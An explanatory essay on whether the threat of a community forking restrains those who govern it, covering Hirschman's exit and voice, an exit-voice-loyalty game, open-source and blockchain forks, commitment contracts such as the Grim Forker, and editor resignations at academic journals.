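# Fork threats: whether the possibility of a community splitting off restrains those who govern it

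## What a threat to split off is, and whom it is meant to restrain

A fork threat is the prospect that some members of a community will leave together, take whatever they can copy or divide, and set up a rival under their own rules. Writers on open-source software, blockchains and online communities often treat this prospect as a restraint on those who govern, and some treat it as the main restraint.

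Suppose an online community has 1,000 members who each pay $50 a year. Its governing body, meaning whoever makes binding decisions for it, raises the dues to $60. If everyone stays, annual income rises from $50,000 to $60,000. But 200 members announce that unless the old dues are restored, they will copy the forum's software and its archive of past discussions to a new site and continue there at $50 a year. If they leave, the old community will collect $48,000 from the remaining 800 members, less than it did before the increase. More members may then follow, because they will have a similar site to move to. Another 100 departures would reduce income to $42,000.

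The governing body might back down. Or it might judge that the 200 people complaining will not leave together, or that the new site will be empty by spring. Most of the disagreement about fork threats is over which of these judgments is right, and when.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, organisation or state that serves them gets worse. They can leave, as when customers buy elsewhere or members resign, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can try to change things from within by complaining, arguing or voting, which he called voice. People can do both, as he repeated in a dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008). His third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes members slower to leave and readier to speak up. Loyalty also grows out of voice, because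 members who believe they have some power over an organisation tend to become fond of it.

Management learns less from exit than from voice. A cancelled membership shows that something is wrong, but very little about what. A complaint is more useful to a management that wants to improve, but it is also much easier to ignore.

Administrators can ignore some kinds of voice more easily than others. In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish affective voice, which tries to move and persuade, as in a debate, from effective voice, which produces a binding result by a known procedure, such as a vote. They argue that commercial social platforms offer a great deal of affective voice and hardly any effective voice. However loudly members in that position protest, administrators remain free to do nothing.

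A fork threat is one way to give such a protest some weight. It is voice, since the members are still inside and asking for something, but its force comes from the possibility that they will leave. The 200 members in the example are writing a letter, but if they left, the organization would lose $12,000 a year in dues at the new rate.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this relationship as a game. Exit causes a loss, but an organisation's leaders may be able to prevent exit by choosing a different policy. Voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting policy. Members must give something up for voice too, but it gives them a share of the surplus that arises when nobody leaves. In the dues dispute, a split would mean that the leavers had to build a new site and lost the company of 800 people, while the old community lost their money. Avoiding the split spares both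 sides these losses, and the quarrel over $50 or $60 is partly about who gets the benefit.

### How a fork differs from leaving

Unlike members who resign one at a time, members who fork leave together, keep what they helped to build, and create a new community that the remaining members could join.

A threat to split off is collective. A person can resign without consulting anyone, but people considering a fork each want some assurance that the others will join too.

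The leavers also take things with them, and "portability" here means how much of what they value they can take. Both sides can have the forum's whole archive, because copying it takes nothing from the original. Money has to be divided, so if the community has $30,000 in the bank, whatever the leavers take leaves less for the others. The name is even harder to share, since two communities that both use it will have to keep explaining which is which.

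Unlike a member quitting a club to stay at home, a fork also gives those who remain a rival group to join, for as long as it lasts. The governing body therefore has to consider the members who might follow later as well as those who first threatened to leave.

In research on exit, leaving to create an alternative is called "entrepreneurial exit", a term Frey and Schneider borrow from an earlier author. They observe that this has become easy online, where opening a new forum or mailing list on a popular platform takes a few steps and usually no money. Persuading other people to use it may be much harder, because these communities have a network effect: each member gets more out of belonging as more people belong. A new site that starts with all of the old archive can therefore still be dull to visit while it has few members.

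The word "fork" also has looser uses. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a fork is the personal copy that a contributor makes before proposing a change to the original, which is routine cooperation. *Exit and voice in free/open source software*, an essay on a programmer's personal site, treats the ability to fork as a third option beside exit and voice, in which a user whose request the developers refuse can find or pay someone else to make the change. This includes private alterations that nobody else sees. Personal copies and private alterations do not threaten a governing body. From here on, "fork" means a split in which a group leaves together and continues the community, project or ledger under its own rules, starting from a copy.

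### How a fork happens in software and on a blockchain

Programmers write software as source code, a text that other programmers can read and edit. Copyright ordinarily forbids outsiders to copy that text without permission. An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to copy the code, change it and pass on the result. A group that has fallen out with a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter the official version, can therefore start its own version without their consent. It copies the code with a single command, chooses a new name and a new place to publish, and announces the new project.

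The new project has to find developers and users, and it has to fix its own faults or keep importing fixes from the original. *Exit and voice in free/open source software* points out that importing becomes harder as the two versions diverge, so a group with unusual wishes has more work to do to stay independent. The essay adds that forking is an option because users can obtain everything the original developers used. Where the developers hold resources that a copy lacks, users fall back on persuasion or ordinary exit.

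The importance of those other resources is open to dispute. *Benevolent Dictators*, a section of an online handbook for people who run open-source projects, argues that control of the official repository (the store from which everyone takes the code) is irrelevant to power, because a person who can lock others out of one copy has no control over the others. This is right about the code but less convincing about the people, since the larger group, or whoever controls the project's website, usually keeps the name and most of the users.

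On a blockchain, people who split off can copy the transaction history as well as the software. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in parallel, each checking every new batch of entries, or block, against the same rules. A change to the rules is called a soft fork if the old software still accepts the new blocks, and a hard fork if it rejects them. After a hard fork, a single chain continues if every user installs the new version. If some refuse, there are two chains, which share the same history up to the split and differ afterwards. The Ethereum blockchain split this way in 2016, into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, in a dispute over whether to undo a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on it.

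The split duplicates the ledger, including everyone's balances. Someone who owned 10 coins before the split owns 10 on each chain afterward and can sell either set while keeping the other. Each kind of coin is worth only what buyers will pay for it, so the split does not double her wealth. Balances are not duplicated when developers copy only the code. Litecoin's developers used Bitcoin's code but started with an empty ledger, so owners of bitcoin received nothing.

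This makes leaving easier for a coin holder than for a member of the dues-paying forum, who has to choose between the two sites or pay twice. The coin holder can keep both sets of coins and wait to see which chain other people use.

### Who governs, and what they could lose

A threat to leave can restrain a governing body only if the departure would hurt it. Dependence, meaning how much the body loses when members leave, varies with who is governing.

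If a majority of 800 members outvotes the other 200 and the 200 leave, the majority loses $12,000 a year in dues, or $15 for each remaining member. It also loses whatever the leavers contributed in work and conversation. Nobody in the majority has the job of worrying about the total loss, and some may be glad that their opponents are gone.

An assembly, a body of members or delegates that decides by deliberation and vote, does have people with that job, but they also want to keep their seats. A delegate could lose her seat if her supporters leave, which gives her a strong reason to seek a compromise, but she might be safer if her opponents leave. The assembly as a whole could lose income and its claim to speak for the whole community, but individual delegates cast the deciding votes, and the same departure affects them in opposite ways.

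When the governor is an AI system, it is less obvious what it would lose if members left, since it pays no dues and holds no seat. A departure could matter to the system if its designers gave it an objective that counts members or their satisfaction, or if its operators lose money when members leave and then correct or replace it. If neither is true, the system will not respond to a threat to split off.

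Frey and Schneider, who write about communities under human administrators, give an example of how the party that decides can differ from the party that loses. When a user leaves one community on a platform in disgust, the community loses a member, but the platform company may be better off because it can add her departure to the profile it keeps of her for advertisers. The same could happen under an AI governor with a company behind it.

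The governors can also leave. Open-source projects often have a "benevolent dictator", a leader whose final say the other developers accept, and *Benevolent Dictators* records that some of these leaders have forked their own projects when most developers wanted to go another way. A majority that depends heavily on one person's work then faces the threat of a fork.

### Threats and splits

A fork threat succeeds when the governing body gives way, or never takes the offending decision, and everyone stays. This makes the subject hard to study, because successful threats leave little evidence.

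*Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of the same handbook for open-source projects, argues that forks are very rare because a fork is usually bad for everyone, and people become more willing to compromise as the threat grows more serious. On this view, forks are rare because the threat restrains those who govern. But forks would also be rare if forking were so hard that no governing body worried about it, so counting forks cannot show which explanation is right.

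Better evidence would be a decision that a governing body changed, with some reason to think that the threat caused the change. This is also hard to find. If the forum's board settles on dues of $55, it may have feared that the 200 would leave, found their arguments persuasive, or discovered that it needed less money than it thought. A threat can also work without anyone stating it, since a board that knows its members could leave may never propose $60.

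A fork that happens is easier to observe than one that is averted, but it shows that the threat failed, either because the governing body did not believe it or because it preferred a split to giving way. The next governing body to receive such a threat may consider it more carefully. A threat is credible if those who make it would gain by carrying it out when ignored. Whether they would gain has little to do with how angrily they word the threat.

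### Three views and four questions

One view is that the right to fork is enough to restrain leaders. *On the benevolent dictator model* (2007) argues that people in software projects can always leave or fork if the leader becomes too unreasonable. Another view is that the threat fades as a community grows. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* documents this pattern in cryptocurrency networks, where early commentators saw the hard fork as an easy and credible way to leave, but its use has declined as the networks matured. A third view, which goes back to Hirschman, is that exit weakens those who stay, because the members readiest to leave are often the ones who would have argued hardest for change.

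These views can each be true of some communities, and their supporters often have different communities in mind. Four questions divide them:

1. Does a fork threat change what governing bodies decide, or does it mostly accompany decisions that they would have taken anyway?
2. Can the leavers take what matters? Code and ledgers copy well. Money has to be divided, and names, reputations and other people may not come at all.
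3. Whom does the threat bind? A maintainer who needs volunteers, a delegate who needs votes and a majority that would happily be rid of the minority stand to lose very different things, and a single member with nobody to leave with may have no fork threat to make.
4. Does it bind an AI system, which might have no stake of its own in whether members stay, and whose operator might have one?

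## When the threat moves a governing body: the game and its conditions

The forum's board has to work out whether the 200 will really leave if it keeps the new dues, and whether losing them would cost more than the increase brings in. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, put both questions into a game, a description of who moves when and what each player ends up with. Their players are a citizen and a government, but the game applies just as well to a member and a governing body.

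### The exit, voice and loyalty game

Before the game starts, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, perhaps by raising a tax. It acted on purpose, so telling it about the problem achieves nothing. Hirschman, by contrast, had in mind a firm that gets worse by accident and would fix the problem if it knew.

The citizen moves first. She can leave, which is worth E to her compared with staying and putting up with the loss. She can stay and say nothing, which Clark, Golder and Golder call loyalty, though it doesn't imply the attachment Hirschman meant by the word. Or she can protest, which lowers her payoff by s. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. Whenever she stays, the government also gets L, the value of the taxes, votes or work it can expect from her.

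| How the game ends | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − s | L |
| She protests, the government ignores her, she leaves | E − s | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, she stays | −s | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts at the end. A citizen whose protest has failed will leave if E is above 0 and stay otherwise, and the government can predict this. If she will stay, ignoring her is worth 1 + L to the government and giving way is worth only L, so it ignores her. If she will leave, ignoring her is worth 1 and giving way is worth L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1.

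A threat to leave therefore moves the government when two conditions hold. The citizen must be better off leaving than staying (E > 0), which makes her threat credible. The government must also value her continued presence more than what it took from her (L > 1), which makes it dependent on her. A government that does not depend on her will let her go, however good her alternatives are.

This also determines her first move. If her threat to leave is not credible, she does not bother to protest. If it is credible but the government does not need her, she leaves without protesting. If the government does need her, she protests and wins, unless E is greater than 1 − s. In that case she leaves, because life elsewhere is so good that even a certain victory is not worth the trouble. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve but send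 their children to a private one instead.

In the dues dispute, keeping the increase would bring the board an extra $8,000 a year from the 800 members who stay, but it would cost the board the $10,000 that the other 200 used to pay. In the game's units, L is 1.25, so a board that cared only about money should give way. If only 100 members were ready to leave, the board would gain $9,000 and lose $5,000, so it should hold firm. Such a board should give way once at least 167 members are ready to leave.

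A government has little reason to take something that it will have to give back, so Clark, Golder and Golder add an opening move in which it decides whether to take the benefit at all. A government that does not depend on the citizen always takes it. A dependent government takes it only from citizens who cannot leave, so those who can leave never have a reason to protest.

Uncertainty changes this, mostly in the members' favour. When a government cannot tell which citizens are able to leave, those who can't may protest alongside those who can, and it may give way to all of them. Citizens' uncertainty about the government helps them less. A citizen who is unsure whether the government needs her may leave without asking for anything, and a government that does need her then loses someone it would have made concessions to keep. A governing body that relies on its members therefore has some reason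 to tell them so.

Giving way is not good in itself. As Clark, Golder and Golder note, the government may have taken away an unfair advantage that some citizens had over others.

### How much a group will put up with

In this game, the value of leaving is fixed for the citizen, but for people considering a fork, it depends on how many others join them.

Suppose that a community of n members is worth v(n) to each of them, and that the governing body takes an amount x from each, in dues, fees or anything else they would rather keep. Call this extraction. In a community of N members, staying is worth v(N) − x. Leaving in a group of k is worth v(k) + a − c, where a is the value of the assets each leaver carries off and c is the cost of moving. The group does at least as well by staying as long as

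x ≤ v(N) − v(k) − a + c.

The difference between v(N) and v(k) is the value that leavers would lose by being separated from those who stay. Portability lowers the limit because it raises *a*, and anything that makes moving inconvenient raises the limit.

In a community of 1,000 where v(n) = 0.1n, full membership is worth 100 to each person. Each leaver takes 15 with them and spends 10 on moving. A group of 600 will then tolerate extraction of up to 100 − 60 − 15 + 10 = 35 per member. A group of 300 will tolerate 65, so halving the group nearly doubles what the governing body can extract from each member.

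Suppose the governing body takes 50 from each of its 1,000 members, and 600 of them are ready to leave. If it holds firm, it collects 50 from each of the remaining 400, or 20,000. If it lowers its take to 35, everyone stays and it collects 35,000. It should concede unless holding firm has some other benefit worth more than 15,000 to it, such as a reputation for not giving in.

The figure of 20,000 overstates what the governing body could collect. A community of 400 is worth only 40 to each member, and these members are paying 50, so they would do better to quit even if they had nowhere to go. To keep them, the governing body would have to cut its charge to 40, for a total of 16,000. If the fork will admit them, even that is too much. Joining the 600 is worth about 50 to a latecomer who brings no assets and pays the cost of moving, while staying is worth 40 even if the governing body charges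 nothing. On these numbers, all 400 leave for the fork.

Lee, Moroz and Parkes analyse how this happens to cryptocurrencies in *The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance* (2020). Users care about a currency's rules and about how many other people use it. A currency also needs a minimum number of users to survive, because exchanges list only a few hundred of the thousands of coins that exist. If a fork attracts too few users, it fails and everyone stays with the old currency. If it attracts a moderate number, both currencies survive. If it attracts so many that the old currency drops below the minimum, those who preferred the old rules have to move too. A majority can therefore impose new rules on an unwilling minority, even though nobody has the authority to do so.

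When members want different things, dissidents who moderate their proposals to attract more people may end up with fewer. In the model of Lee and colleagues, the harm a rule does to a user is the square of its distance from the rule she would like best. Suppose the present rule is at 0 and her ideal is at 10. A fork that moves the rule to 1 reduces the harm from 100 to 81, a gain of 19, while a fork that moves it to 5 reduces the harm to 25, a gain of 75. If she loses 40 by belonging to a smaller network, she will join the second fork but not the first.

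Making it easier to leave can hurt a federation's members, as Bednar (2006) argues in *Valuing Exit Options*. The members all benefit if everyone keeps to the rules, for instance by leaving their markets open, but each would like to cheat a little. They restrain one another by retaliating against cheating. In her basic model the amount of cheating is inversely proportional to the penalty, so halving the penalty doubles the cheating. A member that can leave will do so rather than accept a harsh penalty. If leaving is worse for it than a well-run union but better than being punished, penalties have to be mild, so cheating increases and all the members are worse off, including the one that could leave. Bednar recommends that members in this position agree to make leaving as difficult as possible. Her argument applies where members have to discipline one another, and has less force where the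 problem is a governing body that takes too much.

### Why nobody leaves first

At an extraction of 50, each of the 600 would gain by leaving with the rest. But each has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

| | The other 599 stay | The other 599 leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 50 | −9.9 |
| She leaves | 5.1 | 65 |

She does best to do whatever the others do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Leaving is worthwhile for her only if she believes that at least 225 of the others will go too. So six hundred people who would all rather be elsewhere can stay for years, and a governing body that understands this can safely ignore them.

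Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019), in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem*, found the same two-sidedness among miners, who compete by computer to add blocks to a chain in return for new coins. The coins are worth more when more miners work on the chain. All of them working on a single chain is an equilibrium, but so is a mass move to a new branch, which can happen simply because each miner expects the others to move. Miners cannot spend new coins at once (Bitcoin imposes a delay of 100 blocks), so those with many unspent coins on one branch have a "vested interest" in staying, which can keep a minority chain alive after the majority has left.

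Leaving is harder when the people members want to leave also control the means of doing so. On some blockchains, owners lend the weight of their coins to operators of "stake pools", who write the ledger on their behalf. An owner who wants to withdraw her support needs an entry in the ledger, which operators acting as a cartel can refuse to write. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and Stouka (2021), in *Incentives Against Power Grabs*, propose a rule that dissolves pools at random, after which their members have to register again. A member can then tie her new registration to a message the cartel has been suppressing, such as the announcement of a rival pool, and the operators must record both or do without her coins.

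Even with this rule, the game has two equilibria. In one, the members give in and the censorship continues, and in the other, enough of them rebel to end it. When the game is repeated, Kiayias and colleagues find further equilibria in which more members rebel after seeing the operators censor an earlier rebel. The rule gives members a regular occasion to act, but they still have to guess what the others will do.

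### Commitments to leave together

A promise that binds only if enough others make it removes most of the guesswork about whether they will join. In a *stag hunt*, a joint effort benefits the players if everyone joins but hurts anyone who tries it alone. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) proposes a vote on whether to adopt a new technology. If all the players vote for it, their votes become commitments, and anyone who backs out pays a penalty at least as large as the investment they avoided. The paper compares this to crowdfunding, where backers pay only if a project reaches its target. The 600 could do something similar by signing a promise to leave that takes effect at 500 signatures, so that no signer would end up in a nearly empty forum.

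An outsider can also provide the assurance. *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) studies academic journals whose publisher owns the title while the editors supply the reputation. The editors sometimes resign together to found a competitor. In the model, a scholarly society removes the risk of a failed exit by promising in advance to support the new journal. Cumming expects that either nearly all the editors will leave and a successor will form, or scattered editors will leave without one.

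On a blockchain, a program can enforce the promise. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, Hajjar (2024) designed one called the Grim Forker for use against the governing body of an exchange. (In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds.) On this kind of exchange, people swap one digital token for another by trading with a shared pool. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens in the pool and divide the trading fee in return. The governing body, which consists of the holders of voting tokens, can divert part of the trading fee to itself as a protocol fee. Uniswap, the exchange on which he bases his model, had not yet switched on its protocol fee when he wrote.

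The providers can copy the exchange's code and run a version with no protocol fee. To see whether that possibility restrains anyone, Hajjar first works out what happens when a leading exchange that charges the fee competes with a copy that does not.

Some traders, a proportion σ, use only the exchange with the larger pool, because it gives them better prices and a second transaction would cost extra. The rest divide their trades in proportion to the two pools. If the leader has a share L of the deposits, its share of trade is

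T = σ + (1 − σ)L.

Providers move their deposits until a dollar earns the same on both exchanges. With a trading fee f and a protocol fee p, this means that

(f − p)T / L = f(1 − T) / (1 − L).

From the traders' equation, 1 − T equals (1 − σ)(1 − L), so unless the leader has all the trade, the right-hand side is just f(1 − σ). Multiplying by L gives (f − p)T = f(1 − σ)L, and (1 − σ)L is the same as T − σ. What remains is pT = σf, or

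T = σf / p.

The leader keeps less of the trade as its protocol fee rises, and more of it when many traders insist on the larger pool.

Hajjar writes the trading fee as 1 − γ but then mistakenly sets γ to 0.003, which makes the fee 99.7% of every trade instead of 0.3%. With a trading fee that large, no plausible protocol fee could make the leader lose trade, so he concludes that the leader has a natural monopoly. With a fee of 0.3% and his assumption that σ is 0.2, the leader starts to lose trade when the protocol fee passes 0.06%, the level he treats as typical.

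| Protocol fee | Leader's share of trade | Leader's share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.08% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.10% | 60% | 50% |
| Above 0.10% | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

In the row for 0.10%, the leader handles $600 of every $1,000 of trade, and its providers keep 0.2% of that, or $1.20. The copy handles the other $400, and its providers keep the full 0.3%, also $1.20. The two pools are the same size, so nobody has a reason to move.

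Hajjar puts the point of collapse at 2σf, or 0.12%, where the formula gives the leader half of the trade. But by his own definition, a leader must also have more than half of the deposits, and its share falls to exactly half at 0.10%. Above that, the traders who want the larger pool switch to the copy, and the rest of the business follows. The correct threshold is therefore 2σf / (1 + σ).

The equation pT = σf also shows that the governing body gains nothing by raising the protocol fee from 0.06% to 0.08% or 0.10%. Its income is the fee multiplied by its share of trade, and this product stays at 0.06% of all trade at each of those fees. Above 0.10%, its income eventually falls to zero.

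All of this assumes that the copy already has some trade. If it has none, a provider who moves there earns nothing, so she will not go alone, however high the protocol fee, and the copy poses no threat.

The Grim Forker is a contract meant to start the copy. Providers place their tokens in the contract, which deposits them in the exchange as usual. With every new block, the contract checks whether the protocol fee is above a threshold fixed at the outset and whether the contract holds more than half of the exchange's deposits. If both are true, it creates a copy of the exchange without the fee, moves all its tokens there and locks them in for a time. Providers can withdraw whenever they like before the move.

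Once more than half of the deposits are in the contract, the governing body can either charge the threshold fee indefinitely or charge more and lose its business. It would do the latter only if it cared very little about future income. A provider gives up almost nothing by joining the contract, since her tokens earn the same either way until a fork happens. The contract works like the crowdfunding pledge described earlier, but a program enforces it.

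The argument depends on the providers' confidence that the governing body will back down. A provider who doubts this must consider that her tokens may end up locked in a new exchange. Hajjar also assumes that providers hold no voting tokens and so get no share of the fee they are resisting. His value for σ is a guess.

Commitments can also backfire. Foytik, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery*, simulated disputed changes to Bitcoin's rules in 1,330 valid runs, using real Bitcoin software and varying who supported the change. The contest was serious only when the new rules started with about 45–50% of economic weight, which mostly reflects the coins that exchanges and other large custodians hold. The custodians' importance is partly a result of the simulation's formula for a coin's price, which gives economic weight more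 than twice the influence of mining power. Ordinary users' computers had no detectable influence. When about 21% of the committed mining power was behind the change, committing the largest mining pool to it reversed the outcome. Foytik and colleagues call this effect paradoxical, and it suggests that gaining another powerful ally may not help.

### What an absence of forks can show

Forks are rare both where the threat works and where it is empty, and knowing the limit on extraction is not enough to tell the two cases apart. If the governing body of the 1,000 takes 30 from each member, even though 600 of them acting together would tolerate 35, it may fear a fork or it may not want more.

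Clark, Golder and Golder compare this to a difficulty in the study of war. Crises between states occur only after deterrence has failed, so a researcher who looks only at crises will underrate deterrence. Likewise, a researcher who looks only at forks will underrate the threat of forking. Looking at quiet communities does not solve the problem, because members may be quiet when they are powerful enough to get their way without asking or when they are too weak to bother.

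A change in how easily people can leave can help reveal whether a government depends on them. Clark, Golder and Golder write that for decades most observers thought the East German government was stable and largely independent of its citizens. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. They were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. It had depended on its citizens all along, but nobody could see this while they had no way out. Much else was changing in Eastern Europe that year, so the open border was not the only cause.

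In Cumming's model, a publisher drops an unpopular change before anyone resigns if the editors' threat is credible and the change is worth less to the publisher than the reputation it would lose. Once the editors have launched a competitor, the publisher gains nothing by giving way. At the journals in his study, concessions should therefore come before resignations and hardly ever after them.

He examined all 57 mass resignations that Retraction Watch, a news site about scientific publishing, recorded between 2015 and 2026. Owners reversed their decision after the resignations in only three cases, each a dispute over an individual paper. No owner did so in the 19 cases that involved replacing an editor. By contrast, an editor's appointment at the *European Law Journal* was withdrawn in 2018, while the journal's board was still in place.

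The editors' prospects elsewhere also mattered. Among publisher-owned journals, boards with ties to a scholarly society were 43 percentage points more likely than others to launch or announce a successor. Boards in medicine and the life sciences, where few non-profit organisations are available to host a new journal, were 33 points less likely to start one than those in other fields.

These figures are good evidence that carrying out the threat seldom wins the original dispute. They are much weaker evidence that threats work beforehand, because the list contains only boards that resigned. Publishers who give way early would produce very few late reversals, but so would publishers who never give way at all. The *European Law Journal* counts against the idea that they never do, but it is one journal. (Cumming also discloses a past dispute with Elsevier, one of the publishers in the study.)

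A better test would include the disputes that ended quietly and record when the governing body changed its mind. In the forum's case, raising dues would lose money if 167 members left. We would learn more from a board that held firm when 150 members had signed a binding pledge to leave, but gave way at 170, than from ten years without a fork.

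## The view that the right to fork is restraint enough

On this view, the forum's board would have settled before anyone drew up a pledge. In his handbook chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure*, Karl Fogel asks readers to imagine a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory at any time and move to the copy. She would surely govern differently from a ruler whose subjects had to stay. Fogel argues that the "benevolent dictator" of a software project is in the same position, because an open licence gives the leader no more rights over the code than anyone else has. If the leader made bad decisions, the developers would grow restless and eventually fork the project. Things rarely get that far, Fogel writes, "because the dictator compromises first".

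He concludes that no software project has a true dictator, and that even projects without formal democracy are democracies when an important decision comes up. The developers may all defer to one person, but they choose to do so and can stop.

The claim is only that forkability puts an upper limit on a leader's power. Within that limit, projects can run themselves in very different ways. Fogel does not want every decision to depend on who might consider a fork, because that would be tiresome and take energy away from the work. Much of his chapter describes ordinary procedures such as discussion, votes and vetoes.

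In *Governance without rules*, Scott Peterson, a lawyer at the open-source company Red Hat, argues that the threat of a fork can even take the place of written rules. He compares software projects with the bodies that set industry standards. A firm that dislikes the way a standard is developing usually can't take the draft elsewhere, because the standard's authority depends partly on the body that publishes it, and the licence often prevents it. Standards bodies therefore need detailed rules to keep the process fair, and they work slowly. A software project can start with hardly any rules, because its members can continue elsewhere if the arrangement fails. Their right to fork comes from the licence on the code, and the project's governance documents do not mention it.

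The comparison is suggestive, but Peterson gives another reason for the difference. Standards bodies bring competitors together, and a fair process helps them justify doing so under antitrust law. They would probably keep many of their rules even if members could leave and take the drafts with them.

### Whom the right to fork restrains in software

The right to fork might restrain others besides a project's leader. In *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, Nyman and Lindman (2013) trace the right's effects on the software, the community that develops it and the surrounding businesses.

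A company that sells closed software can stop supporting an old version to make customers buy a new one. If the code is open, someone else can keep the old version going. That may take only one customer with enough money to hire a programmer. People can also revive programs that their developers have dropped. Such revivals made up 7% of the nearly 400 forks in an earlier study that Nyman and Lindman cite.

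The right to fork protects volunteers against a company that takes over their project. If the company buys the business that employs the main developers, the volunteers can still continue the project under another name, as some did with the database MySQL. Nyman and Lindman advise managers to keep the community satisfied, because no business model or system of governance can prevent a fork.

Any firm can sell a rival's open-source program, so good code alone gives no firm a lasting advantage. But Nyman and Lindman stress that the copier has no right to the trademark, starts without the brand's reputation, and may find that the existing developers and users stay with the original. Volunteers who fork a project face the same difficulties.

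People seldom fork small projects to get away from a bad leader. *Exit, voice, and forking* (Berg and Berg, 2020) reports two surveys of why forks happen. The first covered 566 forked programs on SourceForge, a site that hosts code, and identified 381 motives. Only four were disagreements or breaches of trust. Half of the forks added to a program or refined its focus, and a quarter made technical changes, such as adapting it to another operating system. The second survey covered 26 larger and more mature projects, and attributed 46% of their forks to governance problems or cultural differences.

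Most of the forks in the first survey were probably adaptations rather than splits in a community. The second survey suggests that discontent with governance is a common reason to leave projects where there is more to fight over. Neither survey counts the leaders who changed course to prevent a fork, and on Fogel's view they would be the larger group.

### Blockchains as competing constitutions

Copying a blockchain also copies what its members own there, so the argument ought to be stronger for blockchains than for software. Taylor Pearson, who writes about entrepreneurship and blockchains, compares blockchains with states and companies. Citizens need a vote because changing citizenship is hard. Employees need less of a say because they can quit, although people who leave Facebook can't take its database with them. Blockchain users can leave and take the database too. Pearson is therefore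 content for a small group of experts to run a blockchain, since dissatisfied users can start a competitor if the experts go wrong. He holds this view even though he says that quite large holders of bitcoin have almost no influence over its development.

An essay on the blog kwokchain compares the fork to impeachment. No regulator stands above a cryptocurrency, so the fear of a fork has to keep its developers responsive. But a fork protects later buyers less than existing holders, who get both kinds of coin when the currency splits. Someone who buys afterwards usually gets only one kind, and may not realise that she has bet against the other.

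In *Constitutions and Blockchains*, Alston (2020) treats a blockchain's rules as a constitution that has to compete for citizens. When leaving is easy, each decision matters less to those on the losing side. A person who lives near a state border has less to fear from a new state constitution than someone in the middle of the state, and a coin holder can move more easily than either. If a fork preserves the old rules on a second chain, those who lost the vote can still use them.

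Alston thinks easier exit is not always better. A chain that relies on miners for its security needs enough of them to resist an attacker who controls more than half of the computing power, so departures endanger those who remain. He also notes that a blockchain's designers can influence how hard it is to leave, for instance by favouring some kinds of computer equipment over others. This is a problem for the view that the right to fork is restraint enough, because a governing body that can make leaving harder can weaken the restraint on itself.

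A blockchain also competes with currencies that do not share its history. Alston, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders*, count 13,669 cryptocurrencies trading in November 2021, and a user can switch to one of them by selling her coins. Yet Bitcoin and Ethereum together made up about 62% of the market's value. Alston and colleagues infer that most users care more about belonging to a large network than about the features of smaller ones, and that large networks have more leeway in responding to users' demands. If so, competition puts the least restraint on those who govern the largest networks, whose decisions affect the most people. They add that competition improves governance only if users know enough to compare networks' rules, and many buyers are speculators who do not.

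### Why a copied ledger removes lock-in

Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018), in *Blockchain Economics*, offer the most exact argument that copying restrains an incumbent. In their model, users choose between two ledgers based on each one's fees, how many other people use it, and their stake in it. A stake is the value of the records a ledger holds about a user, such as a balance of coins, a credit history or a seller's ratings. The fee stands for anything the people who run a ledger take from its users, including the proceeds of selling their data.

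A hypothetical credit registry holds records worth an average of $30 a year to its users. A new registry opens with no records and charges nothing. If users care strongly about using the same registry as everyone else, the old registry can charge up to $30 a year and keep them all. Even a user whose record is worth only $10 will pay, because she doesn't want to be alone on the new registry. If the new registry instead starts with a copy of all the records, nobody loses a record by moving, and the old registry can no longer charge more for the same service.

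This leaves the problem of who goes first, which could keep 600 unhappy members in place for years. Abadi and Brunnermeier avoid this deadlock with a global game, a model in which each user's impression of the two ledgers contains a tiny error. Some users think the new ledger is so much better that they would move even if nobody else did. Users with a slightly less favourable impression know this and move too, and so on. The same reasoning runs in the other direction from users who would keep the old ledger whatever the others did. The two chains meet at a single dividing line, so the model has one equilibrium instead of two. When stakes are equal, everyone chooses the ledger with the better terms.

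The result assumes that once both ledgers hold the same records, users have no reason to expect others to favour the old one. Real users do have a reason, because everyone was already using the old ledger. Copying the ledger therefore removes one cause of lock-in but doesn't remove habit. The kwokchain essay similarly argues that a fork doesn't guarantee the two chains equal footing, since technical choices and social norms can favour either one.

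Network effects can restrain an incumbent even when nobody can copy its records. Suppose the stakes in the credit registry are spread evenly from $0 to $60, and the new registry sets its fee to earn as much as it can.

| Value to each user of having everyone else on the same registry | Old registry's fee |
|---|---|
| $0 | $40 |
| $20 | $20 |
| $30 or more | $30 |

When users don't care about company, the old registry charges $40 and loses the third of them with the least to leave behind. When company matters somewhat, each departure encourages others, so the registry has to charge less. When it matters a great deal, the new registry can't get started, and the fee rises again. (Abadi and Brunnermeier's solution gives network effects half the strength implied by their formula for users' preferences. The table follows the formula.)

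A copy also needs people to run it. On a public blockchain, anyone can become a miner, so miners follow the users, and competition eliminates the miners' profits. Abadi and Brunnermeier contrast this with a "permissioned" blockchain, where only a known group may keep the records. Members of that group earn profits worth protecting and can collude to prevent a competing fork from surviving, so users could have a complete copy of the ledger but nobody to maintain it.

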